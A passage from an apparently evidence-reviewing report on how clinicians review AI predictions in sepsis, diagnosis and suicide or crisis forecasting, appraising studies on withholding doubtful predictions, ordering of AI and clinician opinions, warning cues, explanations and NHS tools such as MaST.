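Clinicians can quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with a fever and an obvious infection. They take longer with a patient with several other illnesses and vague symptoms, who may be more likely to die however fast clinicians act. Suppose 1,000 patients have clear signs and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have unclear signs and a 20% risk. Suppose also that clinicians confirm 80% of the clear cases within three hours but only 40% of the unclear ones, and that early confirmation has no effect on survival.

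| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with clear signs | 800 | 200 |
| Patients with unclear signs | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths | 160 | 140 |
| Mortality | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Early confirmation has no effect on mortality in this example, but it appears to reduce it by about four percentage points. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and blood pressure, but not for a doctor's impression that a case was puzzling. Staffing could have a similar effect, because staff who are too busy to answer alerts are probably also slow to give antibiotics and to notice when patients get worse.

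The association could still reflect a real benefit, because early treatment of sepsis is important. A cluster randomised trial, as described in the previous section, could test this if it compared deaths among all sepsis patients, whether or not anyone confirmed an alert.

### How far vignettes can be trusted

Researchers can use vignettes to study errors that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a ward. Because they can assign advice at random and keep the patient's details the same, they can attribute a difference in decisions to the advice. Vignette experiments provide good evidence that wrong predictions mislead clinicians and that an explanation or a training course does not reliably prevent this.

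These experiments are much weaker evidence of how often wrong predictions mislead clinicians in practice. Planted errors made up between a quarter and a half of the advice in the experiments on antidepressants, respiratory failure, chest X-rays and mammograms and in Qazi's trial. As in tests on past cases before launch, such frequent errors may keep reviewers more alert than they would be in routine use, making them look better than they are. Vignettes could also make reviewers look worse, because participants cannot return to the patient an hour later or telephone a relative, and they know that nobody will be hurt if they rush.

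Vignette studies also tend to measure whether clinicians correctly answered the question the model was answering. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fails to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a sepsis alert can help by prompting a nurse to visit a patient sooner, even if the nurse already suspected sepsis. The TREWS interviews support this, since clinicians also valued the system for helping them decide whom to see next and for coordinating the team.

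These vignette experiments all concern diagnosis or the choice of treatment. For mental health services, the largest gap is that none tests a forecast, such as the risk of suicide or of a psychiatric crisis. A single outcome cannot prove a forecast wrong, so researchers cannot plant errors in the same way. They could instead replace the model's real estimate with a much higher or lower one and measure how much clinicians' own estimates and plans change in response.

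## Showing predictions so that reviewers catch more errors

A hospital can more easily change what reviewers see than how they reason. It can hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, ask for the reviewer's opinion before showing the prediction, attach a warning, or add an explanation. Researchers have tested all four, mostly in vignette studies of diagnosis. Each can reduce one kind of error and increase another, so the hospital has to know which kind it most wants to avoid.

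### Withholding doubtful predictions

Under selective prediction, the system withholds from the clinician any wrong output it identifies. Developers usually test this by simulation, substituting decisions that clinicians made alone wherever the model would have withheld its output. This assumes that a clinician who is told the model has withheld a prediction decides exactly as they would without a model.

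*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Almost all worked in hospital medicine. Each read nine vignettes based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the team's 2023 experiment. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could need any combination of the three treatments or none. The model scored each diagnosis separately, so it could withhold one score and show the other two.

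All 259 clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of each prediction the researchers had marked as doubtful. The table covers only these doubtful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
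|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Out of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 11 more went without it than when the same clinicians worked without AI, a statistically significant increase. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. The improvement from 50% to 55% is also uncertain, because the researchers compared each group only with the baseline.

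Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment for respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. A hospital that adopted selective prediction as a general safety measure could reduce unneeded treatments but leave missed treatments, possibly the more harmful error, as common as before.

#### Why "the model defers to you" is not neutral

Before they saw any predictions, clinicians in the withholding group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have read it as a "no". The visible predictions may also have drawn clinicians' attention. Suppose a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model gives heart failure a score of 92 but defers on pneumonia. The clinician attributes the breathlessness to heart failure, prescribes a diuretic, and may not think hard enough about antibiotics.

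Clinicians may also have missed more treatments in the cases with AI because these always came after the cases without AI, when clinicians were more tired or hurried. This would fit the similar increase in both groups.

Withheld predictions had less effect on clinicians who had used decision-support software at work. These clinicians missed 35% of needed treatments when working alone and 37% when the model withheld predictions. Clinicians who had not used such software missed 30% and 43%. This could mean that people learn to interpret a withheld prediction correctly. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

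A service could replace the message with an instruction, such as "No estimate for pneumonia. Assess for it before you decide." Nobody has shown that this works better. The service could also hide all of the model's predictions for a patient if any one of them is doubtful. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. In that experiment, withholding the output did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

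A psychiatric crisis model has only one output, so no other prediction can distract the reviewer. But if a team works from a ranked list, withholding a patient's score removes them from the list, and the team can't tell them apart from a patient at low risk. The service needs a second list, of patients without scores, and someone responsible for reviewing it.

#### The researchers knew which predictions were wrong

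Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 with an average accuracy of 10% and showed the other 107, which averaged 91%. This let them study how clinicians respond to a withheld prediction without also testing the software that chooses which ones to withhold. A hospital can't choose that well because it doesn't know the diagnoses in advance.

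Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and the hospital's software withholds half of the wrong ones and a sixth of the right ones. The software then withholds 150 right predictions along with 50 wrong ones. Of the 800 predictions that reviewers still see, 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 6%.

### How a model can recognise an unfamiliar patient

Software in use has to judge from the patient's data alone whether a prediction is doubtful. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model, COMPOSER, that does this in three steps.

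1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, test results and the timing of the measurements into a shorter set of numbers. The developers designed this step to depend less on which tests a particular hospital tends to order.
2. The software compares those numbers with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the new patient is too unlike both, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score.
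3. If the patient is similar enough to the stored examples, a second network estimates the risk of sepsis.

The second step uses a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, the software counts how many stored examples are at least as unusual as the new patient. If the developers have set the limit at 5 in 100 and only 2 in 100 examples are that unusual, the software withholds the score. A mistyped value, many missing tests or a kind of patient the developers never studied can produce this result.

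Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at two US health systems. COMPOSER labelled about 20% of predictions as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and about 8% for patients with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld during the hours when a warning would have counted.

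In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. However, the share of alarms that were right barely changed, from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both figures count alarms in the same way, true alarms must also have fallen by about 84%, even though the researchers had set both models to catch 80% of cases. A hospital should therefore check the reduction on its own data. Withholding scores may also account for only part of the reduction, because the two models differ in other ways.

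COMPOSER has since gone into live use. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes how the model uses patients' records every hour in emergency departments and rejects unfamiliar cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that its introduction at two departments in San Diego was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. This result comes from a quality improvement project and cannot show how much withholding scores contributed.

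#### What to do with an indeterminate case

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest telling the clinician why the software withheld the score. If tests are missing, for example, the message could recommend ordering them. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases weekly or monthly, because a rise may mean that the patient population has changed and the model needs retraining. An audit team could use this figure as a sign of drift before it has any outcomes to check.

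Even a patient who resembles many others in the training data can be ambiguous, if some of those patients died and others survived. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model that predicts death from sepsis and flags such patients for a clinician. The San Diego developers' newer system instead passes uncertain scores to a language model, which considers 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and others that resemble it.

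None of these methods will reliably catch a confident error about a familiar kind of patient. For example, one biased model in the 2023 experiment overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, who are common in any hospital. The methods may also miss suicide-risk scores that are too low for a group whose suicide attempts staff often fail to record.

Some unfamiliar patients are easy to identify without special software. For example, a rule could withhold the Birmingham crisis score for anyone with fewer than two earlier crises, because the developers studied no such patients.

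### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A hospital can show the prediction straight away or ask the clinician to record an opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared these approaches in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use the AI's analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. The system also showed where the AI and the physician agreed and disagreed.

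| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's average score is 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract, and neither group of physicians differed significantly from it. The two groups also did not differ significantly from each other, though the trial was too small to detect a difference of only three points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient's care.

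This result does not show that reviewers catch more errors when the AI goes first. The AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points, so any arrangement that brought their answers closer to the AI's would have raised their scores. The researchers also planted no errors in the AI's advice to test whether physicians would reject them. In the AI-second group, the advice raised physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered them in 8%.

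#### When the AI copies the clinician

Asking the clinician first can also make the AI's second opinion less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases. The physician's answers were in the AI's input and sometimes influenced its list, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in simulations, where a clinician's view could make a language model's advice better or worse.

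To keep the clinician's opinion from influencing the AI's answer, the software can simply generate the answer from the case alone and hide it until the clinician has finished their assessment. A conventional risk model doesn't have this problem unless the clinician's opinion reaches it through the patient's record.

#### Evidence from wrong advice

Clinicians who can answer correctly on their own may still change their answers when a model is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

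Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether seeing an AI prediction before or after making a diagnosis affects how often people follow wrong predictions. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each, and the AI was wrong about two or three of the 12. Physicians either gave a diagnosis before seeing the prediction, or saw the prediction first and then reconsidered without it. Their final accuracy was about the same either way.

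The researchers also counted "deferential" physicians, who gave no correct answers on the photographs the AI got wrong. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first with a written explanation. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for having the clinician decide first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, presents it as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

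The evidence is weaker than that, because the experiment divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation. Each had about 19 physicians, so a difference of 19 percentage points is roughly four people. The task was also so hard that unaided physicians were right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about three quarters of physicians who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential (0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74).

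A better reason to ask clinicians first is that seeing a low score may stop them from raising concerns about a patient the model has missed. In the Toronto study, clinicians working without the model's output identified about 14 of the seriously ill patients it had missed. Recording clinicians' opinions first also gives the hospital the separate estimates it needs to audit their reviews.

A ranked list makes it difficult for reviewers to judge patients independently of the model's prediction, because a patient's presence on the list reveals a high score. A mental health team could name the patients it is most worried about before it opens the list. The service could also add a few patients with lower scores without marking them, so that reviewers have to assess each person on the evidence. Either change takes staff time, and the extra patients would displace others if the list has a fixed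 length.

### Prompts to think again

A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to the predictions that most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 physicians in Pakistan who had training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

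Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other rated the particular recommendation with a percentage and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models. The plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial explains the colours:

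- **Red** meant that the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange** meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green** meant that all three models were 100% confident.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, a recommendation with an average rating of 70% would get a red light, and one with a rating of 95% would get an orange light.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers cases with both sound and flawed recommendations. If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered the overall score by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable,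 the cues offset about half of that loss.

The overall score could also hide a harmful effect. A red light on a sound recommendation might lead physicians to reject it, and clinicians already reject too much good advice. The physicians saw the traffic light and the general reminder together, so the trial cannot show whether the reminder alone would have been enough.

The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect. The researchers had altered the recommendations, and a capable language model that had not made the mistake could detect it. When a model makes a natural mistake, other models trained on similar material may make the same one and fail to flag it. The light would then be orange or even green, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light. Before using such a system, a hospital should test it on the model's own errors and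 count how many get each colour.

A traffic light would be harder to build for a crisis forecast, because a second model cannot look up the right answer. Models that used the same records would also lack the same information. A service could still give reviewers the equivalent of the first cue, such as "about one in seven flags is followed by a crisis". This might stop a nurse from reading a flag as a diagnosis, but it would not show her which flags to doubt.

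A note beside a prediction is easy to ignore, while an alert that interrupts the clinician, as some suicide-risk alerts do, is harder to miss but takes time from other work.

### Explanations

Explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice in the antidepressant and respiratory failure experiments, although in theory they let a reviewer see flaws in a model's reasoning. The dermatology study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, suggests that the effect of explanations depends on who reads them.

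Besides the physicians, Xu and colleagues tested 623 people without medical training, who had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs each person saw. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much each addition changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

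| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. They were persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation matched the mole's uneven shape to the standard warning signs. The mole partly showed those signs, so a reader without training could not tell that the conclusion was wrong.

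Lay people still did best overall with written explanations, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. It would therefore improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time (4.8 ÷ 11.3). Even then, it could do serious harm if the errors include melanomas that people now ignore.

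#### Were the physicians really resistant?

Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the primary care physicians' accuracy, whatever type of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians, but they were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in the chest X-ray and mammogram experiments, where clinicians usually did much better with good advice.

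A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, which fits the results of the mammogram experiment.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the prediction and a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could help a service that sends uncertain decisions for a second opinion.

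#### When explanations helped specialists

Two experiments with specialists had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a standard answer with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

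Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its diagnosis was then right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard answer and 65% for the first item on the list. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to show every group the same diagnoses.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compares the same 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. They were significantly more accurate with the explanations, and the less experienced dermatologists gained about as much as the others.

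An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check. The alert for Ruth listed her heart rate, so her nurse could check the reading and find it was misleading. A fluent paragraph about why her symptoms suggested sepsis might have been more convincing, but it would not have exposed that error. Similarly, a crisis score could list "three missed appointments since 1 March", which a nurse can compare with the record and perhaps explain by a change of address.

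Patients and relatives usually can't make such checks. A service that shows them a prediction through an app should not assume that a clear explanation will help them notice a mistake. The results for lay people suggest that it may make mistakes harder to notice.

The table compares the design choices by the errors they affect.

| Design choice | Error it reduces | Error it may increase | Strength of the evidence |
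|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold predictions likely to be wrong | Unneeded treatment after a wrong prediction | Missed treatment, if clinicians read a withheld prediction as a "no" | Moderate for clinicians' reactions (one randomised vignette study, 259 clinicians); weak for real use, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong |
| Withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients | False alarms caused by faulty or unusual data | Missed cases, if staff treat "indeterminate" as low risk | Moderate for the software (515,720 patients' records); weak for its effect on reviewers |
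| Ask the clinician first | Following a wrong prediction without forming an independent opinion | Rejecting good advice; a language model may also copy the clinician | Weak (small groups and no difference in final accuracy) |
| Show the AI first | Mistakes the clinician would have made alone | Following a wrong prediction | Moderate when the AI is more accurate than the clinician (70 physicians); the trial had no planted errors |
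| Add accuracy cues and a traffic light | Accepting flawed advice | Rejecting sound advice marked red, or accepting wrong advice marked green | Moderate for planted errors (one randomised trial, 72 physicians); untested on natural ones |
| Explain predictions to clinicians | Rejecting good advice, and possibly accepting bad advice | Accepting a wrong prediction that sounds plausible | Mixed (benefits for radiologists and dermatologists, but no clear protection in other experiments) |
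| Explain predictions to lay people | Rejecting a correct prediction | Accepting a wrong one | Moderate (one randomised experiment, 623 people) |

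## Human review of suicide and crisis predictions in practice

None of the experiments described so far gave clinicians a wrong forecast of suicide or psychiatric crisis, so evidence about reviewing such forecasts has to come from services that use them. Some teams receive a regular list of their highest-risk patients. In other services, a doctor sees an alert when a patient checks in, or a coordinator contacts the patient's clinicians. Nobody can check the forecast itself, so review mostly means deciding whether to call, question or reassess the patient. Most studies have counted those decisions, and few have measured whether patients had fewer crises or suicide attempts.

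### The Birmingham crisis lists

The Birmingham trial ran from November 2018 to May 2019. Sixty clinicians, 51 of them nurses, in four community teams reviewed 1,011 entries on fortnightly lists of 25 patients. Garriga and colleagues asked the clinicians to complete two forms for each entry. The clinicians completed the first form for 935 entries, rating the patient's risk and stating what they would do.

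| Clinician's answer | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No action, risk already being managed | 613 | 65% |
| No action, contacted the patient in the last seven days | 144 | 15% |
| Will see the patient in person | 71 | 8% |
| Will telephone the patient | 43 | 5% |
| No action, do not agree with the assessment | 65 | 7% |

The study's finding that clinicians disagreed with only 7% of predictions comes from the last row. This figure may understate disagreement, because disagreeing was one of five answers to a question about action. A nurse who thought a score was too high but already saw the patient every week could reasonably have answered that the team was managing the risk.

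On the same form, clinicians rated 351 patients (38%) as low risk. They recorded 65 disagreements with the model, so they rated at least 286 patients as low risk without recording a disagreement. These answers can be consistent, because most patients on such a list will not have a crisis within 28 days. A nurse may accept that someone is among the 25 most at risk and still think a crisis unlikely. The form did not ask for a probability, which would have shown how far the clinician and the model differed. The 7% disagreement rate is therefore a poor measure of how often clinicians would override the model, and it does not show how often they caught an error.

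The second form, a week later, asked whether the prediction had helped. Clinicians completed it for 856 entries.

| What the prediction helped with | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Managing caseload priorities | 268 |
| Trying to prevent a crisis | 175 |
| Identifying a patient's deterioration | 159 |
| Nothing, it was not useful | 340 |

Garriga and colleagues report that predictions were useful in 64% of cases. That figure is the 602 positive answers divided by all 942 answers, but there were only 856 forms, so clinicians must have chosen more than one answer on some of them. If nobody chose both "not useful" and a positive answer on the same form, clinicians found the predictions useful on 516 of the 856 forms, or 60%.

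The answers also varied widely between teams. "Not useful" made up 25% to 29% of the answers in three teams but 71% in the fourth, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A trust that had piloted the lists only in the fourth team would probably have abandoned them.

Clinicians planned a new call or visit for 114 entries, about three on each list of 25. Garriga and colleagues describe these as patients who would not otherwise have received attention. In interviews, clinicians also said they valued the lists for finding people they might have missed.

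#### What the missing control group leaves unknown

Every team in the trial received the lists, so there was no comparison group to show how many of the 114 contacts would have happened a few days later anyway, or whether they prevented any crises. The contacts may also have taken time away from patients who were not on the lists.

A week after the first review, clinicians had lowered their rating for 17% of patients and raised it for 8%. The extra attention may have helped, but these changes cannot show that it did, because the model selects people when their scores are high and some would have settled without help. For example, an unplanned contact raises the score sharply but has almost no effect on it two weeks later.

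The trial also does not show that the teams needed this particular model. A simple rule based on the patient's diagnosis and the time since the last crisis had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with the model's 0.797. A list based on that rule might have prompted many of the same calls.

The model's AUROC was also 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients. Reviewers might have corrected some of the resulting errors or added to them, but Garriga and colleagues compare the reviewers' answers by team, not by ethnicity.

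### MaST in NHS trusts

Several NHS trusts now use the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST), a commercial tool from the data company Holmusk, for a similar purpose. It ranks patients by how likely they are to need crisis services within 28 days. *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the tool from the records of 2,620 patients in one trust and tested it on 107,879 patients in five others. Its inputs include recent crises, contacts with services, detention under the Mental Health Act, housing and employment. The fifth of patients with the highest scores accounted for between 64% and 80% of crises.

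MaST is still spreading. Bradford District Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Roll-out of decision support tool for community mental health services* (2026) announced its introduction there in May 2026. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust's *New digital tool helps nurses provide mental health support* promotes it as a way for nurses to prioritise care in ten minutes a day. Ruth's clinicians needed nearly 20 minutes for one alert, so ten minutes is enough to sort a caseload but not to check the predictions behind the order.

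#### Mersey Care

The most favourable figures come from Mersey Care, a trust in north-west England. The Health Economics Unit's *Management and Supervision Tool (MaST) in the community mental health service* reports that crisis rates began to fall as the trust introduced MaST and that hospital stays became shorter. It estimates a saving of £1.7 million in six months.

These changes are weak evidence that MaST prevented crises. The covid-19 pandemic began shortly after MaST's introduction, and the trust was also reorganising its services to move care out of hospitals. A new data system had changed what staff recorded and left little earlier data for comparison. The evaluators partnered with Holmusk, which has used the report in its business cases. Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *Evaluating a digital tool to manage caseload and care*, a second account of the same work, acknowledges that it was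 "challenging" to show MaST's effect.

#### Greater Manchester

A newer evaluation gives more information about how staff use the scores. The University of Manchester funded it and carried it out with the local trust and Holmusk. The Health Research Authority's *The value of AI in mental health services* summarises the results. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the researchers conducted 85 interviews with community staff and observed 90 meetings and supervision sessions. They also tested the algorithm on the records of 35,943 patients.

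MaST predicted crises well, with an AUROC of 0.85. The top fifth of scores contained 75% of crises, and the top two fifths contained 88%. Yet staff relied more on their experience and continuing contact with patients than on the scores. They found MaST helpful for other tasks, such as seeing who had gone too long without an appointment and preparing for supervision. Heavy caseloads, gaps in training and awkward data systems also limited its use.

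Staff who rely on their own knowledge may be overlooking good predictions, or they may know things the records lack. The evaluation did not compare staff members' forecasts with MaST's for the same patients, so it cannot show which is true. The algorithm is accurate and has been in use for years, but the published summary gives no result for crisis rates, so there is still no good evidence that it prevents crises.

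#### What happens to patients with low scores

A low MaST score can also affect a patient's care. According to the Zero Suicide Alliance, the scores helped Mersey Care identify people who might be better supported by primary care or a voluntary organisation. Moving these patients could free time for those in greater need, but it makes a missed crisis more dangerous because the patient may no longer have a mental health team.

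Greater Manchester's community teams had about 10,000 patients and recorded 2,767 crisis events in a year, or about 212 every 28 days. If each event involved a different person and MaST ranked patients as accurately as in the evaluation, roughly 25 of those 212 crises would occur among the 6,000 patients with the lowest scores. A clinician should therefore review a patient as carefully before any transfer as after a high score. NICE's advice against using risk tools to decide who receives treatment covers suicide and self-harm, but the same worry applies to predictions of crisis service use.

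### Pop-up alerts in neurology clinics

An alert can reach a clinician while the patient is in the room. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of alert in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They chose neurology clinics because some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely screened for suicide risk.

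When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance that the patient would attempt suicide within 30 days. The estimate was 2% or higher at 596 of 7,732 visits. At about half of these visits, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician's work. At the rest, the record showed only a small notice reading "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to move the cursor over it to see the same window.

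| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Notice only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, without any alerts, these clinics documented an assessment at 8% of visits by similar patients. The passive notice therefore seems not to have increased assessments. A hospital that displays scores this way cannot assume that anyone reviews them.

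The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did, but in 58 of the 121 cases where they chose to assess the patient, the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked the option just to close the window.

The trial measured whether clinicians acted, not whether they caught the model's errors. In the pop-up group, clinicians chose not to assess the patient at 168 visits, and nobody knows how many of those decisions were right. Their 40 optional comments help little. Of these, 32 concerned whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative, and only four said that the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

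The response might also fade in routine use. The trial's 71 clinicians each saw an average of about four pop-ups in six months, too few to show what happens when clinicians tire of alerts.

#### Why no recorded events is not good news

Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt, a psychiatric admission or a related emergency visit within 30 days of any of the 596 visits. This is not evidence that the pop-ups prevented harm, because the other group also had no such records, even though its clinicians hardly ever assessed the risk.

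The result instead raises doubts about the predictions or the records. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the trial's 561 patients. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, an earlier test of the model across the medical centre, found that one person in 271 in the highest-risk group attempted suicide and one in 23 had recorded suicidal thoughts. At those rates, the trial would have had about two attempts and 24 patients with recorded suicidal thoughts. Chance could easily explain the absence of attempts, but not the absence of recorded suicidal thoughts. Either these neurology patients had a much lower risk than others with similar scores, or their records missed most of the suicidal thoughts.

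The trial was also much too small to show whether the pop-ups prevented suicide attempts. If one patient in 271 attempted suicide and pop-ups halved that rate, researchers would need about 12,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial that compares the pop-up with usual care.

#### The waiver of consent

The patients did not consent to the trial because the medical center's ethics board waived consent at the researchers' request. The researchers argued that asking for consent could prompt a conversation about suicide even when a clinician had good reason to disagree with the alert, which would bias the results.

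This is a reasonable argument about the experiment. A consent form that mentioned suicide would have reduced the difference between the groups, and clinicians in both could still assess anyone. But a patient might still object to the prediction itself. Someone who visits a neurologist about headaches may not expect a suicide risk score in her record, or want the neurologist to see it.

A hospital running a similar trial could tell people more without spoiling the comparison. For example, it could post a general notice that its clinics use models to estimate health risks, including suicide, and explain how to object. A letter sent afterwards only to the patients in the trial would be worse, because it would reveal that they had scored high.

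### Clinicians, models and both together

Asking a clinician to review a suicide prediction makes most sense if the clinician can add something to it. Clinicians do better in larger and more recent studies than in the 2014 comparison described earlier.

#### The Mass General Brigham study

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a study of 89,957 patients assessed between 2019 and 2023 at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The 2,577 clinicians who assessed them used a structured interview and then rated each patient's suicide risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers trained models on the 87 items that clinicians recorded during the assessment. The table shows how well the ratings and the best models predicted a suicide attempt within 90 days.

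| Where the assessment took place | Patients who attempted suicide | AUROC of clinician's rating | AUROC of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The model was more accurate in every setting, but clinicians had collected all the information it used. They had asked useful questions and recorded the answers, then lost much of that information when they reduced it to a single rating. A hospital could not replace the interview with the model, because the interview supplies the model's inputs.

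As in the Toronto study, the comparison somewhat favours the model, because a four-level rating cannot rank patients finely. Clinicians also act on their ratings, whereas nobody used the model's scores to decide on care, so any attempts clinicians prevent probably make their ratings look worse relative to the model.

#### Combining the clinician's forecast with other information

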